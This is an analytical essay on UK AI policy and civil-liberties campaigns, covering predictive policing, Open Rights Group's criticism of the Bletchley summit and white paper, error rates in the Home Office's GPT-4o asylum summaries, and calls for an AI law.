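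The feedback loop is strongest for offences that the police discover themselves, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglary, which victims usually report wherever the patrols are. The National Police Chiefs' Council made a similar point in reply to Amnesty, telling the Guardian that forces used data to send limited resources to the areas with the most reported crime. This is a fair defence of a burglary map, but it does little to justify a forecast built on stop and search records, which partly measure where officers chose to stop people.

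Risk scores for individuals have failed more clearly. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), an article for the civil liberties group Liberty, describes a database built by Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police. The database held data on more than 90% of the city's population, including mental health records, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. Models built from it gave risk scores to adults and children.

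The authorities quietly shut down two of the models after years of use, when they found the scores inaccurate and unfit for operational use. The police said an ethics group reviewed their AI systems, but a records request in 2023 showed that the group had held no meetings. The force had decided that no model raised potential ethical issues. The Bristol case shows that authorities can withdraw a bad model without a ban, but may first use it for years without telling the people it scores.

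### The call for a ban

According to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance*, ORG coordinates a coalition of the same name that began in June 2024. On 26 July, three weeks after Labour took office, 17 organisations signed the coalition's letter to the home secretary, Yvette Cooper. The letter asked her to ban predictive policing of both people and places, and biometric surveillance such as live facial recognition (Safety Not Surveillance, 2024).

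For other police technology, the coalition wanted a public register of every system, independent assessment and consultation with the communities affected. It also asked for a right to a prompt human review and a written explanation from a person. Chitseko, then ORG's pre-crime programme manager, told Computer Weekly that without strong regulation the police would continue to use AI systems that "infringe our rights".

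The coalition's argument about the presumption of innocence is strong against systems that score people, who may come under suspicion for something they have not done. It is less convincing as a case against all forecasts about places. The letter's definition is broad enough that it could arguably cover software that sends patrols to streets with many reported burglaries, and the coalition did not explain why a ban would be better than strict rules on the data such software may use.

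The government has not adopted the ban. In January 2026, the Home Office announced a £115 million investment in Police.AI, a national programme to spread AI across all 43 forces in England and Wales, according to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reported in June that the programme was meant to speed up investigations and automate paperwork, which could free 3,000 officers for frontline work. Much of this is unrelated to predicting crime, and ORG acknowledges that the tools range from administrative software to risk scores.

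That same month, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that forces should not have to wait for legislation whenever they want to use a new technology. Cardoso agreed that a new law for each tool would be impractical. She proposed a single legal framework instead, under which Police.AI would have the power to regulate forces, and only tools that are effective, safe and compatible with human rights would be funded.

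Open Rights Group was still calling for bans in September 2026, when its *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* asked the new prime minister to prohibit AI meant to predict crime or assess a person's risk of criminal behaviour, as well as AI that makes decisions about people in areas such as welfare, policing and asylum. These demands go further than the 2024 letter, which would have allowed other police systems to contribute to decisions as long as a person was meaningfully involved.

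## What did she criticise in the UK's AI policy?

Burke's known criticism of AI policy in general comes from her statement before the AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023. That statement followed from an argument ORG was already having with ministers about how to regulate AI.

### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. Ministers proposed no new statute or regulator, though they expected to give regulators a duty to have regard to the principles later.

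Ministers favoured this approach for its flexibility. The same AI model can be harmless in a shop and dangerous in a hospital, so they wanted regulators who knew each field to judge the risk. They also feared that detailed legislation would quickly become outdated and put companies off. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asked that October how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand".

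ORG had objected to an earlier version of the plan, a policy paper that ministers published in July 2022 on the day they introduced the first DPDI Bill. *ORG response to the DCMS policy paper* says the government had promised to use the white paper to address requests, including one from the ICO, to extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions. Instead, ministers moved to cut back Article 22, which gives people an enforceable right, and announced that the new principles would not be binding.

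ORG's best argument was that regulators need powers in statute before they can enforce anything. In the second version of Dawn's case, an official refuses her claim because of a computer's warning. The ICO could not order the DWP to follow a principle of "contestability", even though that principle sounds like what she needs. It could only enforce data protection law, which gave her no special right to contest that decision.

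Some of ORG's other arguments were weaker, including its claim that computers are deterministic and so their behaviour can always be explained. An engineer can often repeat the calculation behind a risk score without finding a reason that a claimant could understand or dispute.

In June 2023 ORG joined Liberty, the Child Poverty Action Group and others in signing Public Law Project's *Key principles for an alternative AI white paper* (2023). They made five demands:

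- mandatory transparency
- clear accountability at every stage
- public consultation before government uses a new tool
- a specialist regulator that could help people get redress
- a ban on uses of AI that threaten fundamental rights

The transparency demand would have helped Dawn most, because it covered tools that support significant decisions as well as tools that make them. The DWP would have had to tell her about the warning, list the program on a public register and publish an assessment of its risks. The new regulator could have audited the program without waiting for her to complain.

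The signatories did not name the uses they wanted to ban. They said researchers still had to work out what meaningful human intervention looks like, a question ministers had also left open in the DPDI Bill.

### The letter before the AI Safety Summit

Sunak invited governments, AI companies and researchers to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Shortly beforehand, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter calling the event a missed opportunity. ORG coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 48 unions, and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI.

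The letter's signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the main American, European and international union federations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also names Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had also advised the government. The letter described the summit as a closed event about remote risks, dominated by the companies that build AI systems. It contrasted those risks with people losing jobs to an algorithm or facing unfair loan decisions because of their postcode.

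In the coordinating groups' comments for the press release, Burke criticised the state's use of AI, while Kate Bell of the TUC talked about hiring and firing and Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data about "narrow interests". Burke said the agenda's focus on "future, apocalyptic risks" belied the harm that public bodies were already doing with AI and automated decisions. In Open Rights Group's release, she also said the government had excluded people experiencing those harms, along with critical experts and activists, and had let businesses that profit from AI "set the UK's agenda".

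Burke criticised both who attended the summit and what they discussed. These were separate complaints, because a summit that included benefit claimants could still have had the wrong agenda.

### Who was in the room

Burke was largely right that the people affected were left out. The guests were mostly from governments, companies, universities and research institutes, and the TUC complained that unions and wider civil society were not properly represented. Someone wrongly flagged by a fraud model would have had no obvious way to get invited.

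She overstated the exclusion of critics. The government invited the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which both supported the letter, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which is known for exposing racial bias in facial recognition. The letter described civil society's involvement more cautiously, as "selective and limited".

The evidence that companies set the agenda is also mixed. Sunak's refusal to rush into regulation suited them. But he complained that the only people testing the safety of AI were those developing it, and said he had put £100 million into a government taskforce to test models independently. A government that wanted to leave the companies in charge had little reason to set up its own way to check their claims.

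### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Sunak defended the agenda in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said people need not lose sleep over existential risks yet, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if those risks materialised. He wanted countries to agree a first international statement about them.

The summit's organisers had also said they left out most other problems, such as bias, discrimination and job losses, because they thought existing international bodies and national policies could deal with them better. They said they did not mean to play these problems down. One discussion on the first day covered bias and election disruption, but only in connection with frontier models. The DWP's fraud models were much simpler and fell outside the summit's scope.

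Burke's complaint about priorities is much stronger against the government's whole programme than against the summit. A two-day summit can reasonably cover one subject, and pandemics and engineered weapons cross borders, while Parliament can fix the British benefits system by itself. But the organisers were leaving her concern to domestic policy, where the government had a white paper not backed by statute and a bill that cut data rights.

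The case for paying attention to catastrophic risk has become stronger since 2023. It rests partly on the fact that nobody can undo a pandemic engineered with a model's help, whereas a tribunal can restore Dawn's benefit. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, tightened its safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

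AI systems also act with less supervision than they used to. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers, describes AI agents that make decisions and pursue objectives independently or in groups. Yet British regulators cannot test a model before its release or block a dangerous one. Developers work with the government's AI Security Institute only if they choose to, according to Amnesty in Salisbury & South Wiltshire's *AI, Protest and Surveillance* (2026), which summarises the committee's findings.

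Nobody can estimate the chance of such a catastrophe by counting past cases, as one can with wrongly flagged Housing Benefit claims. The size of the risk is therefore uncertain, but that is a poor reason to wait for the first case before acting.

ORG still prefers Burke's order of priorities. Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott, an Oxford human rights researcher, wrote its September 2026 paper on AI in the public sector. In ORG's press release, *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026), he urged those in government to focus on the harms and risks "that exist now". But a model that could help someone build a weapon is a risk that exists now, even if the harm has not happened.

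A law that made developers test their models, report failures and answer to a regulator would help with both concerns. The joint committee wants such a law, partly because developers can currently pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and those organisations are often less able to spot a fault.

It takes an audit of the DWP's own program in use to reveal that it wrongly flags too many disabled people, because tests of frontier models will not show this. Claimants also need to know that the program exists. A strict law on frontier models could therefore fail to help Dawn.

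The two concerns can also compete for staff and money. The AI Safety Institute grew out of Sunak's taskforce. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias. That may be a sensible division of labour, but another body would then need the powers and budget to handle bias.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

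Labour published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan, and ministers agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations. Clifford told public services to "scan, pilot, scale", meaning look for promising tools, test them quickly and spread the ones that work. He also wanted regulators to report each year on how they had helped AI innovation and growth.

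Burke's known statements for ORG all predate the plan. In a September 2026 paper, ORG criticised the wider strategy, which it thought ministers had adopted mainly for economic reasons. Jim Killock, ORG's executive director, said the promised efficiencies were "likely to prove exaggerated" and that departments risked becoming locked into a few American suppliers. ORG's press release put the number of public AI contracts at about 1,500, worth a reported £3.35 billion, citing a procurement tracker run by the data company Tussell.

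According to ORG, the government thinks AI could help save between £45 billion and £87 billion a year. ORG calls such savings unproven and suggests that errors, legal challenges and human checking could use them up. This scepticism is fair, but it does not show that a particular tool wastes money. The government's approach depends on departments stopping or fixing tools that perform badly in pilots, and the Home Office has provided a test of whether that happens.

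### AI in asylum decisions

The Home Office uses two AI tools when deciding asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in other countries. Both use GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI. The Home Office rolled out the search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026.

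The Home Office had tested the summary and search tools first. According to Electronic Immigration Network, the Home Office found that the summaries saved 23 minutes per case and the search tool 37 minutes, and that neither appeared to affect the quality of decisions. However, it had to remove 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or incomplete.

ORG commissioned a legal opinion from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, and published it in March 2026. The barristers concluded that failing to tell claimants about the tools was likely to be unlawful because it was unfair. They also thought the Home Office might be breaking data protection law if claimants could not correct mistakes in the summaries. They saw a significant risk that faulty summaries would lead to decisions based on errors of fact.

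Open Rights Group's headline, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, is slightly bolder than the one from the barristers' own chambers. Cloisters Chambers' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful* limits the conclusion to "aspects" of how the Home Office uses the tools. The conclusion is legal advice that a campaign group paid for, and a court could disagree with it. Sara Alsherif, who runs ORG's work on migrants, called for an immediate ban on the tools.

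ORG then investigated for six months. Two MPs, Labour's Bell Ribeiro-Addy and the Greens' Carla Denyer, put eleven written questions on the subject to ministers. ORG combined the answers with two ministerial letters and replies to freedom of information requests, and published the results on 12 October in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026).

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed the first check. The specialists rechecked 56 summaries and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the sample. ORG compared both figures with the pilot's 9% and concluded that the error rate had risen.

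ORG also objected that the specialists had checked only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. The small share matters for catching mistakes, because nobody in the Home Office gave the other summaries a similar check, but it matters less for estimating the error rate. If the Home Office picked the 203 cases at random, the true failure rate on the second check is probably between 10% and 20%. But ORG could not establish exactly how the specialists decided a summary had failed, so the comparison with the pilot is uncertain.

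Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, found a partial answer in a Home Office disclosure. A summary fails if the specialist finds it useless for getting to know the case or gives it a low score for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on that score alone.

In an invented example, a woman tells her interviewer that police detained her in January and again in March. The summary mentions only January, but everything in it is true and it gives a fair idea of the case, so it could pass. If she later sends a letter about March, a caseworker who relied on the summary might think she had made up the second detention. The failure rate could therefore miss some of the most damaging errors.

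Claimants would also struggle to correct a mistake in the AI summary of their interview. They can correct the interview record, but the Home Office does not show them the summary. Anna Turley, the minister responsible, confirmed in August that it does not specifically tell them about the use of AI either, so they are unlikely to think of making a subject access request for the summary. The rules on solely automated decisions would not normally help them, because a caseworker makes the decision.

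Ministers reply that caseworkers still read all the evidence. Illingworth doubts this fits with the 23 minutes saved, since that saving came from getting through the transcript faster. Both claims can be true, because people read faster when they know what to expect. But a bad summary could lead caseworkers to expect the wrong things.

ORG also tried to test the efficiency claim. It found that the Home Office had made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Staffing, policy or the mix of claims could explain both changes, so they do not show that the tools slowed the system, but the minutes saved in the pilot have not yet made it visibly faster.

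ORG asked the Home Office to suspend both tools, commission an independent audit and request an inspection by the borders and immigration watchdog. The Home Office has refused an audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", though it already uses them across the asylum system. The case for an audit is very strong, particularly because Turley said testing of the search tool had ceased. The case for suspension is harder to judge without knowing how often caseworkers miss important facts when they work without a summary.

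The government also keeps a public register of the algorithms its departments use. Neither tool is on it, and the Home Office says it is completing the entries retrospectively.

### The demand for an AI law

In another report, on 27 October, Open Rights Group (ORG) listed further uses of AI in immigration, including age estimates for asylum seekers and a system that gives suspected sham marriages a red or green light. In *New report* (2026), ORG complains that "there is no regulation" and that Labour broke a manifesto promise. The first claim is too strong, since data protection, equality and human rights law all apply to the Home Office. The joint committee's description of the law as "patchy and confused" is more accurate.

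Burke's second complaint also needs qualifying. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour has not passed such a law, but it would have addressed the summit's concerns more directly than Burke's. Under the rules as promised, the Home Office could still have used a summary tool without telling claimants.

The joint committee went further in September 2026 and called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. But it credited the government with important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. Ministers had until 14 November to respond.

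They had still not done so on 1 December, when ORG and nine other signatories wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) repeated the 2023 demands for a regulator and for bans, and asked for legal duties on everyone from developers to users. It also called on Britain to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and to allow no exemptions that would weaken people's protection. The last demand will probably be the hardest to win, because the police and the Home Office already rely on exemptions in data protection law.
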